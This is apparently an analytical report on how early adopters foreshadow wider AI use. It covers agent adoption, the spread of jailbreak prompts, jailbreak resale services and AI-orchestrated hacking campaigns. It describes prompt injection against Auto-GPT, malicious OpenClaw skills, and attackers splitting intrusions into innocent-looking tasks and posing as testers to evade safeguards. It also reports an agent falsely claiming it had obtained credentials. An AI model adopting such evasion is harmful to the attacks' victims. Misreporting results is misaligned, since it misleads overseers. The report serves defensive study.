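The clearest product of this approach is Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who do not program. Fortune (2026) reported in January that users with no programming background had used Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Anthropic released Cowork that month, after users pointed out that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a set of unofficial interview notes, adds that one data scientist at Anthropic worked out how to open a terminal just to query a database, and that the whole data science team had followed within a week. Colleagues who sit near each other can copy a habit quickly, so the general public is unlikely to adopt one as fast.

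In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny calls his team an early indicator of what will happen in engineering, and engineering an early indicator for everything else. The first claim has some support. Half of a recent audience of start-up founders told him that Claude Code wrote all their code, though he concedes that coding is "solved" only for simple projects like his own. The second claim is less certain. Software accounted for nearly 50 per cent of the agent actions that Anthropic examined among customers who build their own products on its models, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but checking an agent's legal or medical work can take as much expertise as doing it, so people in those fields may be slower to stop approving each step.

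### Competence and mastery

Knowing the subject of a task can put a user ahead, as can hours of use and skill with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how much this knowledge helps, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce, and a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

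A session counted as a verified success if it achieved what the user wanted and left solid evidence, such as a passed test or the user's confirmation. Novices met this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, while groups from the middle of the scale upward met it in 28 to 33 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from moving from novice to the middle of the scale, and further expertise added at most five percentage points.

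Experts got more work out of the agent with each instruction, typically about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices failed and left without any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else. Being a programmer by profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs.

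The ratings may exaggerate the effect of knowledge. The model rated both expertise and success from the same record, and it based the expertise rating partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user whose session happened to go well may therefore look more expert. Experts may also be more likely to run tests, which would leave more evidence of success.

If competent users do nearly as well as experts, many other people should soon be able to adopt the practices that experts develop today. This supports studying early users to anticipate what will spread, but it weakens the case for watching only the most expert, who may not be far ahead. However, the study is a poor guide to who discovers new uses. It compares sessions matched on the kind of work, the subject and the estimated value of the task, so an expert who tries something nobody else has thought of would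 have few matches. A single discovery would also hardly affect an average over 400,000 sessions.

The mix of work also changed during the study. Writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to 20 per cent of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. The people who had used a programming agent for other kinds of work were evidently ahead of a trend. The figures do not show whether the change came from new users or from established users doing different work.

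### Agents that users built themselves

Independent programmers built popular agents well before the large developers sold them widely. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT. A user gave it a goal, and the program prompted the model for a plan and a next action, carried out the action, sent the result back to the model and prompted it again. BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima published at about the same time, kept a list of tasks. It had the model do the first task, add new ones based on the result and reprioritize the list. Within weeks Auto-GPT was one of the most popular projects on GitHub.

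These programs made agents popular, but academics had already described the basic loop. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The hobbyists added programs that anyone with some technical skill could run, and brought in many people who wanted to use them.

The agents mostly disappointed their users. They repeated steps, lost track of the goal and ran up bills for calls to the model. One user told Auto-GPT to destroy humanity, and it did little more than search the web and post some boasts on Twitter. The agents' achievements in 2023 showed very little of the danger, and an observer would have learned more about the future from what people were trying to do with them.

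Auto-GPT also had permission problems that later agents would share. By default it asked the user to approve each action, but its documentation warned against using a "continuous mode" that skipped approval. In June 2023, the security firm Positive Security showed that text on a web page could lead Auto-GPT to run an attacker's code. Even if the user was approving each action, the attacker could disguise what the user was agreeing to. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, almost two years after Auto-GPT, and faced the same problems with users tiring of approval requests and with instructions hidden in content the agent read.

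Two years is ample lead time, but nobody in 2023 could have known how long it would be, because it depended on when the models became good enough. According to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, even Claude Code suited people poorly in its first months because the models weren't yet good enough. Early users can show that a need exists without showing when anyone will be able to meet it.

OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can act through its user's accounts, spread much faster. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it got its present name. Reuters' *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (2026) reports that fans used it to keep up with email, deal with insurers and check in for flights. An agent needs passwords or other credentials for such tasks. The security company Adversa AI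 says that more than 100,000 developers had given OpenClaw theirs within weeks, and that the program stored them in plain text.

OpenClaw's users could extend it with add-ons called skills, which other users wrote, and criminals soon exploited this. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 malicious skills that researchers found between 27 January and 1 February. The skills were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media, and their instructions tricked people into installing password-stealing software.

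According to Securonix, another security company, the official collection held 5,705 skills by 7 February, and nobody formally reviewed them. Securonix cites estimates that between 12 and 20 per cent were malicious or vulnerable. Even if all 230 known malicious skills had been in the collection, they would make up about 4 per cent of it. The rest may be mostly carelessly programmed skills, or malicious ones that ThaiCERT's researchers had not found. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to give high estimates.

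The number of OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet grew from roughly 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, according to a Censys count reported by Adversa AI. The number doubled about every day and a half, so an observer who checked weekly would have seen a small problem one week and a large one the next. Some of the increase may reflect better searching for exposed machines, but even a much slower rise would leave little time to respond.

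Examining OpenClaw's code could have given an earlier warning than studying its users. Securonix found that the program's default settings left its control page open to the internet without a password. A security researcher who read the code in November could have predicted that widespread use would expose many people, but would not have known that this project, among the many agents on GitHub, was about to become popular. With a record of which projects skilled users were adopting, the researcher might have predicted its popularity too.

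In February 2026, three months after OpenClaw's launch, its creator, Steinberger, joined OpenAI. Sam Altman said that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and that the original project would continue under a foundation with OpenAI's support (Fortune, 2026). The hire shows that OpenAI expected demand for such agents, but not that ordinary people had started using them. In the about two months between OpenClaw's release and the discovery of the malicious skills, anyone watching its early users could have seen them give an agent their passwords and install add-ons written by strangers.

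## How jailbreaks spread from specialist communities

People who build agents usually want others to try them, but not everyone who writes jailbreaks does. Some publish at once for the attention, while others keep a working method quiet because the developer will block it once it is known. The author's motives therefore partly determine how early outsiders can learn of a jailbreak.

### Prompts from ChatGPT's first year

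*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest record of how jailbreaks spread, covering December 2022 to December 2023. It collects 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three websites where people post prompts, and two existing datasets. It counts 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks, mainly because users had tagged them that way.

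The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79 per cent of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept posting over more than 100 days and shared an average of nine prompts each. Even if none of their prompts overlapped, these 28 accounts supplied only about 250 of the 1,405 jailbreaks, so anyone who followed only those accounts would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 clusters of similar texts, which they call "communities". They counted how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another, linked pairs that were similar enough, and ran an algorithm to find clusters in the resulting network. About 90% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters typically came from two accounts, appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest came from an average of 24 accounts, appeared on seven sources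 and lasted 208 days.

Unlike most studies of lead users, this count includes failures as well as successes. If we treat the 11 large clusters as the kinds of jailbreak that spread, an observer who raised an alarm over every new kind would have been right in about 8 per cent of cases.

Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The earliest large cluster began on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, with an average lag of 23 days. With the average lag, a developer that needed a week to notice a prompt and two weeks to block it would have finished two days before the prompt reached websites.

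One cluster, which the researchers named "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. It began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which people explicitly asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The cluster lasted 159 days, so someone who watched only Reddit would have discovered it 17 days before its last recorded prompt.

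Anarchy's secrecy gave it a long lead time but also hid it from most observers. If this is typical, the communities that could give the most warning are the hardest to watch. The researchers saw Anarchy early only because they had joined the right server, which they found by checking the 20 largest results for "ChatGPT" in a public directory. More careful groups would not be listed there, and researchers cannot measure the lag for a prompt that never leaked, so the longest lead times are probably well over 142 days.

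The 23-day average was already becoming outdated when the study ended. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75 per cent of the jailbreaks, and two of the large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, a site for sharing prompts. Shen and colleagues conclude that users had begun to offer prompts and models together as a service.

Part of this apparent shift may have come from more people writing erotica, rather than from jailbreakers moving. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) re-examined 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the Shen team's public collection. They excluded 1,036 of them, all from FlowGPT, as single-purpose role-play scenarios, often written to get sexually explicit stories.

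### A model of novices and experienced users

Piet and colleagues wanted to know which jailbreaks people were using on each day of 2023. They had no access to providers' logs, so they used 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted prompts up or down. To estimate use from votes, they assumed there were two kinds of user. Novices want anything that works and mostly come across famous prompts, while experienced users follow whatever is attracting attention at the time.

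If prompt *i* has *v*ᵢ net votes, a novice chooses it with probability *v*ᵢ divided by the total votes for all prompts. An experienced user chooses it with probability d*v*ᵢ/d*t*, the rate at which it is gaining votes, divided by the sum of those rates. Negative values count as zero. An invented example with three prompts shows how much the two probabilities can differ.

| Prompt | Total votes | Gain this week | Chosen by novices | Chosen by experienced users |
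|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5 | 81% | 10% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 16% | 20% |
| C | 20 | 35 | 3% | 70% |

If the weekly gains stayed the same, C would pass B after a little over three weeks and draw level with A after 16 weeks, at 580 votes each. The experienced users' favourite would become the novices' favourite about four months later. But if people lost interest in C next week, it would remain obscure, and the experienced users' preference for it would have been a false alarm.

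The model is an assumption, since nobody observed either group choosing prompts. Piet and colleagues also assumed that each group accounted for half of all use. The formula makes experienced users early in this dataset, so the data cannot show that real experienced users are ahead of anyone.

The dataset also leaves out the period that matters most for early warning. Piet and colleagues treated the day a prompt did best in the voting as the day it first appeared, and ignored its earlier votes. This was reasonable because they were training software to detect jailbreaks.

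A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own labels, it missed about 0.3 per cent over the whole period and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. Most jailbreaks of 2023 evidently changed slowly enough for a defender to keep up without anyone reading the forums. However, jailbreaks may really have been changing faster, since the formula for novices keeps popular old ones in circulation.

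### How skilled the specialists were

Specialist communities would be more valuable to watch if they produced better jailbreaks than other people. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) looked for signs of this in 2.2 million conversations, some from hackers at the DEF CON security conference. It measured length, variety of words, readability and other kinds of complexity. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, even among the specialists.

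The study's definition of a jailbreak weakens this result. It counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's words as toxic, and as a success if the software rated the reply as toxic too. An exchange of insults would therefore count as a successful jailbreak, while a polite request for help with a crime would not count even as an attempt. This makes the study better evidence that abusive conversations are simple than that skilled jailbreak attempts are.

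Creo and colleagues also found that toxic replies became less common in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, while users' own toxicity remained level. They attribute the drop to model updates. They worry that academics could upset this balance by publishing methods more sophisticated than any users devise, which ordinary people could then copy. In that case, researchers would have the new methods first, and their papers would be easy to monitor.

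By 2025, prompts from the forums had little success against leading models. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 distinct prompts between January and May 2025, 43 per cent from Discord and 31 per cent from Reddit. It tested each prompt in 71 rewritten forms on nine commercial models, and 2 per cent of the tests succeeded. The highest-scoring prompt reached 47 out of 100 on the study's risk scale, where high risk starts at 67.

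In the Shen team's tests, by contrast, the best prompts succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two figures are not comparable, because many of the 71 rewrites may have broken a prompt that originally worked. Gasmi and colleagues also state that communities often share methods weeks or months before formal assessments cover them. The researchers took a single snapshot, so they did not measure any lag, although they designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days.

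### Developers and public jailbreakers

Developers had plenty of time to respond to public jailbreaks in 2023, but they were slow to do so. One of the most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November, 71 per cent of the prompts succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

Developers now look for such warnings. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic says it pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and has prepared several kinds of rapid response. It also pays bounties for serious findings. Elsewhere, Anthropic writes that it expects people to keep finding new jailbreaks, and that it plans to detect them and keep improving its defences.

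The best-known public jailbreaker uses the name Pliny the Liberator and posts results on X soon after a new model comes out. OpenAI had trained its open-weight models, which anyone can download, to resist jailbreaks. *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Pliny got past their safeguards within hours of their release in August 2025. OpenAI could apply what it learned from this to its next models, but it could not change copies that people had already downloaded.

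People usually jailbreak a big new model within days of its release, so developers gain little from predicting a jailbreak or hearing that one has happened. They need to know what the jailbreak makes possible and whether other people can repeat it.

Hired experts increasingly find jailbreaks before the public does. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation, describes how the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many hacking tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, and developed some of them within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks the institute reported. A forum could not have given earlier warning of these methods because its members did not yet have the model.

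### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strong safeguards against hacking. It trained the model to refuse and also ran separate classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Someone who talks the model out of a refusal still has to get past the classifiers.

Pliny soon claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only already public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material from it. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restriction within days.

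Pliny and Anthropic were partly using different definitions of "jailbreak". Pliny probably had one in the usual sense of a way to get past a refusal. Anthropic reserved the word for methods that defeat the main safeguards and give real help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic's definition is more useful for judging danger, although the company was also judging its own product.

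Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US government learned of this and imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

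During the suspension, Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report and says Anthropic did not pay her, called it "the model working as intended" for defence (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

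The government received a warning within three days, about as early as possible. But it had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was, and users lost access to the model for nearly three weeks over a capability that, according to Anthropic's evidence, other models already had.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it is classed as informational and not scored further. The Amazon finding would presumably have been classed this way.

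On the last of these measures, a public technique gets the maximum score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a sensible way to rank present danger, but a severe technique may score lower while there is still time to act than after it has spread. A developer using the scale for early warning would also have to estimate how soon others are likely to find the technique, and could not score one like Anarchy's at all until somebody leaked it.

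### Resold access

As safeguards improved, some people stopped sharing jailbreaks and started selling access to them. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool that a seller advertised on the criminal forum BreachForums in February 2025. The tool was xAI's Grok with added instructions to ignore its safeguards. SC Media reports asking prices of up to $5,000 for such tools.

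By August 2026, access to jailbroken models was much cheaper. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that anyone could find through Google. Paid plans cost $12.99 to $99 a month and allowed roughly 200 to 1,800 messages. Kriminal's operators claimed it had its own model, but ThreatDown found that it sent customers' requests to commercial models along with a jailbreak and returned the answers.

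The evidence is strongest for Grok. ThreatDown found xAI listed as the main supplier in the website's code. When the researchers asked, the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4, although the code listed versions of Grok 3. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that nothing else confirmed this, and the code did not show how Kriminal obtained access.

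In a paid jailbreak service, Mollick's "elites" sell to his "kiddies". One person has to find a jailbreak and repair it when it stops working, while the customers need no skill and never have to see it. An observer of forums will then find fewer prompts and more advertisements. The advertisements are easier to find than a private Discord server because sellers have to be visible to potential customers, but they appear later, after somebody has a method reliable enough to charge for.

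A reseller can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, so strong safeguards at one company may only send the reseller to another. Protection remains uneven even in simple cases. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard found a simple prompt that made ChatGPT produce graphic images and also worked on Grok. Some sellers openly advertise a lack of safeguards. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) describes one that cut its price in October 2026, days after researchers disclosed serious flaws in software behind most of the world's websites.

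Kriminal's website listed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but nobody has verified these figures. Even if they are right, the average is only about eight messages per user, and the cheapest paid plan allowed 200 a month. Most users had probably tried the free version and done little with it.

### Demonstrations and harm

None of these studies counted how many jailbreaks led to real harm. Public databases do not provide this number either, because they list demonstrations alongside real harm. OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) classifies the Grok-4 jailbreak as realised harm based on what the model wrote. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which reporters testing safeguards used a publicly documented jailbreak to get OpenAI's models to give instructions for making weapons.

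| Case | Who found or sold it | When | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Outside researchers | Within 48 hours of release | Demonstration, logged as harm |
| OpenAI's open-weight models | Pliny | Within hours of release | Demonstration |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Before release | OpenAI mitigated the reported attacks |
| Fable 5 | Pliny | Soon after release | Disputed demonstration |
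| Fable 5 | Amazon researchers | Within three days of release | Demonstration, then suspension |
| Kriminal | Reseller | Reported in August 2026 | On sale to criminals, no victims identified |

The five discoveries in the table were demonstrations, and the one commercial service has no known victims. But harm from jailbreaks can go unreported. Researchers and public jailbreakers announce their results, while a scammer who uses a jailbreak to write a convincing email has no reason to, and the victim cannot tell how the email was written. The Record reports that researchers at the security company Cato Networks found criminals had jailbroken models to help with phishing emails and malicious code, but the number of people harmed is unknown.

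Public jailbreakers therefore show early that a safeguard can fail, but they reveal much less about what others will do once it has. The prompts that Piet and colleagues excluded suggest that in 2023 many people wanted explicit stories, a demand that few developers would treat as an emergency.

A provider could learn more by finding the accounts that used each new public jailbreak and tracking what they did next. Anthropic's review of Fable 5 was a step in this direction, although it could find only the misuse that its monitoring detected. Resale makes such a review harder because thousands of a reseller's customers may reach the provider through one account, which makes a curious teenager and a professional fraudster look like the same user.

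## Whether skilled attackers show what other attackers will do next

Public jailbreakers usually stop once they have shown that a safeguard can fail, whereas attackers use the model against somebody. AI companies publish reports on some of the attackers they catch. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state operation in which an AI agent did most of the work, and predicted that the techniques would spread. Ten months later, it reported that every class of attacker it had investigated was working the same way. These two reports are the best evidence so far that an advanced attacker can show what others will do next.

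### The campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

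People chose the targets, and the agent then searched for weaknesses without guidance. A person had to approve the move from searching to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

The group's scaffold divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to copies of the agent, and kept track of the results over several days. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They mostly used free, standard security-testing tools. The agent mistakenly claimed to have obtained working credentials and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

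The group had built its system mainly from common parts, so Anthropic expected others to be able to do the same. It wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, and that the techniques "will proliferate across the threat landscape." Anthropic did not give a deadline for this prediction, or say how many attackers, or which kinds, would have to adopt the techniques for it to be correct.

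### Who worked this way by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five sets of attackers who used agents for much of their hacking.

| Attackers | Motive | How they used agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | Espionage | Agents automated much of the work, but a person made each targeting decision |
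| Chinese-speaking group | Espionage | Agents looked for software flaws and collected information around the clock |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Extortion | Agents worked for hours or days with little supervision |
| Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier attacked hotel-booking sites | Extortion and resale of data | Agents worked for hours or days with little supervision |
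| Lone French-speaking activist | Political | Agents worked for hours or days with little supervision |

The activist, working alone, tracked 42 targets, mainly European political parties and organisations connected with them, and got inside at least 14. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

Anthropic dates the activist's campaign to spring 2026, roughly six to eight months after it detected the state group and four to six months after it reported it publicly. An organisation that read the first report could have done a lot to prepare in that time. But the earliest cases in the second report date from December 2025, so some attackers may have been working this way within weeks of the first report.

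The state group may not have been the first to develop the method. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into networks, decide what to steal and set ransom demands. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic identified this activity in June, three months before it detected the state campaign. Anthropic says people directed the earlier attacks much more closely, so the state group did take the method further. But someone who watched only governments for new methods that summer would have missed the criminal's earlier attacks.

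Working for a state doesn't guarantee skill either. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates. The August report describes North Korean workers who held programming jobs at foreign companies even though they apparently couldn't write code without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send.

### A score for 832 banned accounts

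Guru and colleagues examined a much larger group of attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
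| Threat | 0–35 | The attacker's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, and other intelligence about them |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how easily the attacker could automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Security specialists traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact. This makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any of the three will fail. But someone who has built working malware and has no known victim scores zero. Adding the scores might give the same account 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 55, which is enough to attract an investigator's attention. The disadvantage, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the sum measures how worrying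 an account is and doesn't predict whether its attack will work.

The researchers tested whether skilled attackers were the most dangerous by removing technical skill from the score and comparing skill with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques an account used was about as weak a guide, and its correlation with the score was 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

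A correlation of 0.28 makes skill somewhat useful for finding dangerous accounts. If both measures followed a bell curve, the most skilled tenth of the accounts would include about 21 per cent of the most dangerous tenth, about twice as many as a randomly chosen tenth would. But a company that investigated only the most skilled tenth would miss almost four fifths of the most dangerous accounts.

The stage at which attackers used AI was a better guide. Most wanted help with preparation, and 67 per cent used the model to develop malware. Only 54 accounts used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and these had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this difference probably comes from how the score is calculated, because it includes potential damage, and an attacker who is already inside a network can do more damage.

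The state campaign scored 100 and used 30 techniques. That is almost twice the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the campaign's scaffold set it apart, because the agent could link one stage of an attack to the next and decide what to try. This is plausible, but the score has no separate part for scaffolds, and an account needs full marks in all three parts, presumably including skill, to reach 100. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on what investigators saw in one campaign and much less on the statistics for 832 accounts.

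### Why skill can predict methods but not dangerous accounts

Advanced attackers could still show what others will do next, despite the weak correlation. The correlation compares attackers over a single period, whereas early warning depends on who does something first and who does it later.

In a hypothetical group of ten expert attackers and 90 novices, five of the experts build a scaffold that can run an attack by itself. In January, when they build it, only experts have it. By July, 45 novices have copies, so half of each group has the scaffold and an attacker's skill no longer predicts whether they are using it. The experts' behaviour in January was an excellent guide to what the novices would do, and the correlation with skill disappeared because the novices adopted the scaffold too.

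We should therefore expect a weak correlation once a method has spread from experts to novices. But the correlation would also be weak if experts had never been ahead. Guru and colleagues calculated it for the whole year. Separate figures for each half would help distinguish these explanations, because if methods were passing from experts to novices, the correlation should have been higher in the first half.

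The study contains some direct evidence of spread. In the second half of the year, more attackers with low or medium skill used models during live operations, which a much smaller high-risk group had mainly done before. Finding valid accounts inside a victim's system became 8.9 per cent more common, while phishing became 8.6 per cent less common. These changes are modest, and the early group was high-risk but not necessarily highly skilled.

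It makes sense for a provider to study a few advanced attackers closely to learn what to look for, and then look for it in every account. Anthropic is moving in this direction by developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack or choose their next move without a person, regardless of how skilled the person who started them is.

### A ransomware seller who could not program

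A case from Anthropic's August 2025 report is a good test of this approach. A person in the UK had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic concluded that, without Claude, the seller apparently could not have written the encryption or the parts that hid the program from security software.

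A company that watched only skilled users would have missed this person. But security specialists already had names for the methods Claude used to hide the program, so someone who studied expert malware writers would have known what kind of product to expect, though not who would sell it.

The seller arguably fits von Hippel's definition of a lead user better than many skilled programmers do. They had a strong need and expected to profit from meeting it. They may also have been early in selling malware they could not have written themselves, but this is hard to tell because writing malware was the most common use of AI among the 832 accounts and became slightly less common during the year.

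Anyone on the forums could read the seller's advertisements, but only Anthropic could see that its model had written the ransomware. Anthropic published the case about seven months after the first known advertisement. It did not report how many people bought the ransomware or whether they used it, so an additive score is useful for accounts like this one.

The case also shows a problem with how Guru and colleagues measured skill. They had Claude grade each attacker based on the attacker's prompts and tools, and the grade combined the person's own ability with the expertise the work required. These can differ widely, as when a novice asks for expert-level malware. The correlation of 0.28 therefore partly reflects the expertise required, and a separate measure of attackers' own ability might have given a different result.

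The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Anthropic discovered this person through Clio, its tool for summarising conversations. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, within two hours of Claude writing them. Nobody could have responded to that program in two hours, so a useful warning would have to cover the general practice of writing malware this way, and come early enough for defenders to prepare before the next program appeared.

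### Better detection and selected cases

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others.

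That is a large improvement for six months, but it is possible. The second half began around September 2025, when Anthropic detected the state campaign. The company then expanded its detection systems and improved the software that looks for hacking. More capable models could also have raised the scores, because the vulnerability part measures how much help the model can give. In that case the danger would have increased even if the attackers hadn't changed.

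The way Anthropic chose the accounts may also have weakened the correlation between skill and danger. It included only banned accounts that it could describe in detail. Either skill or a lot of harm might have been enough to attract an investigation, so unskilled attackers who did little harm may be missing. Leaving them out would make skill and danger look less closely related than they are among all attackers.

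The September 2026 report has a similar limitation. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. One prominent case each of state, criminal and political hacking would be enough to say that a method had reached every class of attacker. The cases are good evidence that very different people can now work this way, but they don't show how many do. Anthropic also made the original prediction and later judged whether it had come true.

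Attackers who gave AI more autonomy did not always do more harm. In several of the most serious cases in the September report, a person directed every step, so a company that watched only for autonomous agents would have missed them.

Some attackers don't have accounts of their own. The activist worked for a month with access keys stolen from other people, so the activity appeared under the names of legitimate customers. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the criminal who had attacked booking sites also used stolen keys. Anthropic found no connection between these cases. As with the libraries that separately programmed internet search, when unconnected people do the same thing, it may be a sign that the practice will spread. Stolen keys are also a problem for any study that follows accounts over time, because the person using an account may change without notice.

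None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The criminal from the booking-site attacks tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. These reports therefore show only what attackers can do with generally available models.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft saw

In October 2025, after Anthropic had detected the state campaign but before it told the public, OpenAI published a much less alarming assessment. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that attackers were using new tactics or that OpenAI's models had given them new offensive capabilities. OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster.

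The two companies disagreed less than it seems. The state group used familiar tools, and Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of its later cases depended on an entirely new technique either. But the amount of human work an attack required had changed. Someone who looked in the autumn of 2025 only for new techniques would have found nothing alarming in either company's records.

OpenAI may also have had different attackers. The case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mainly about scams and influence operations. When it announced the report, OpenAI noted that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each company may then see only part of an attack, and an attacker who looks harmless to one may be getting more dangerous help from another.

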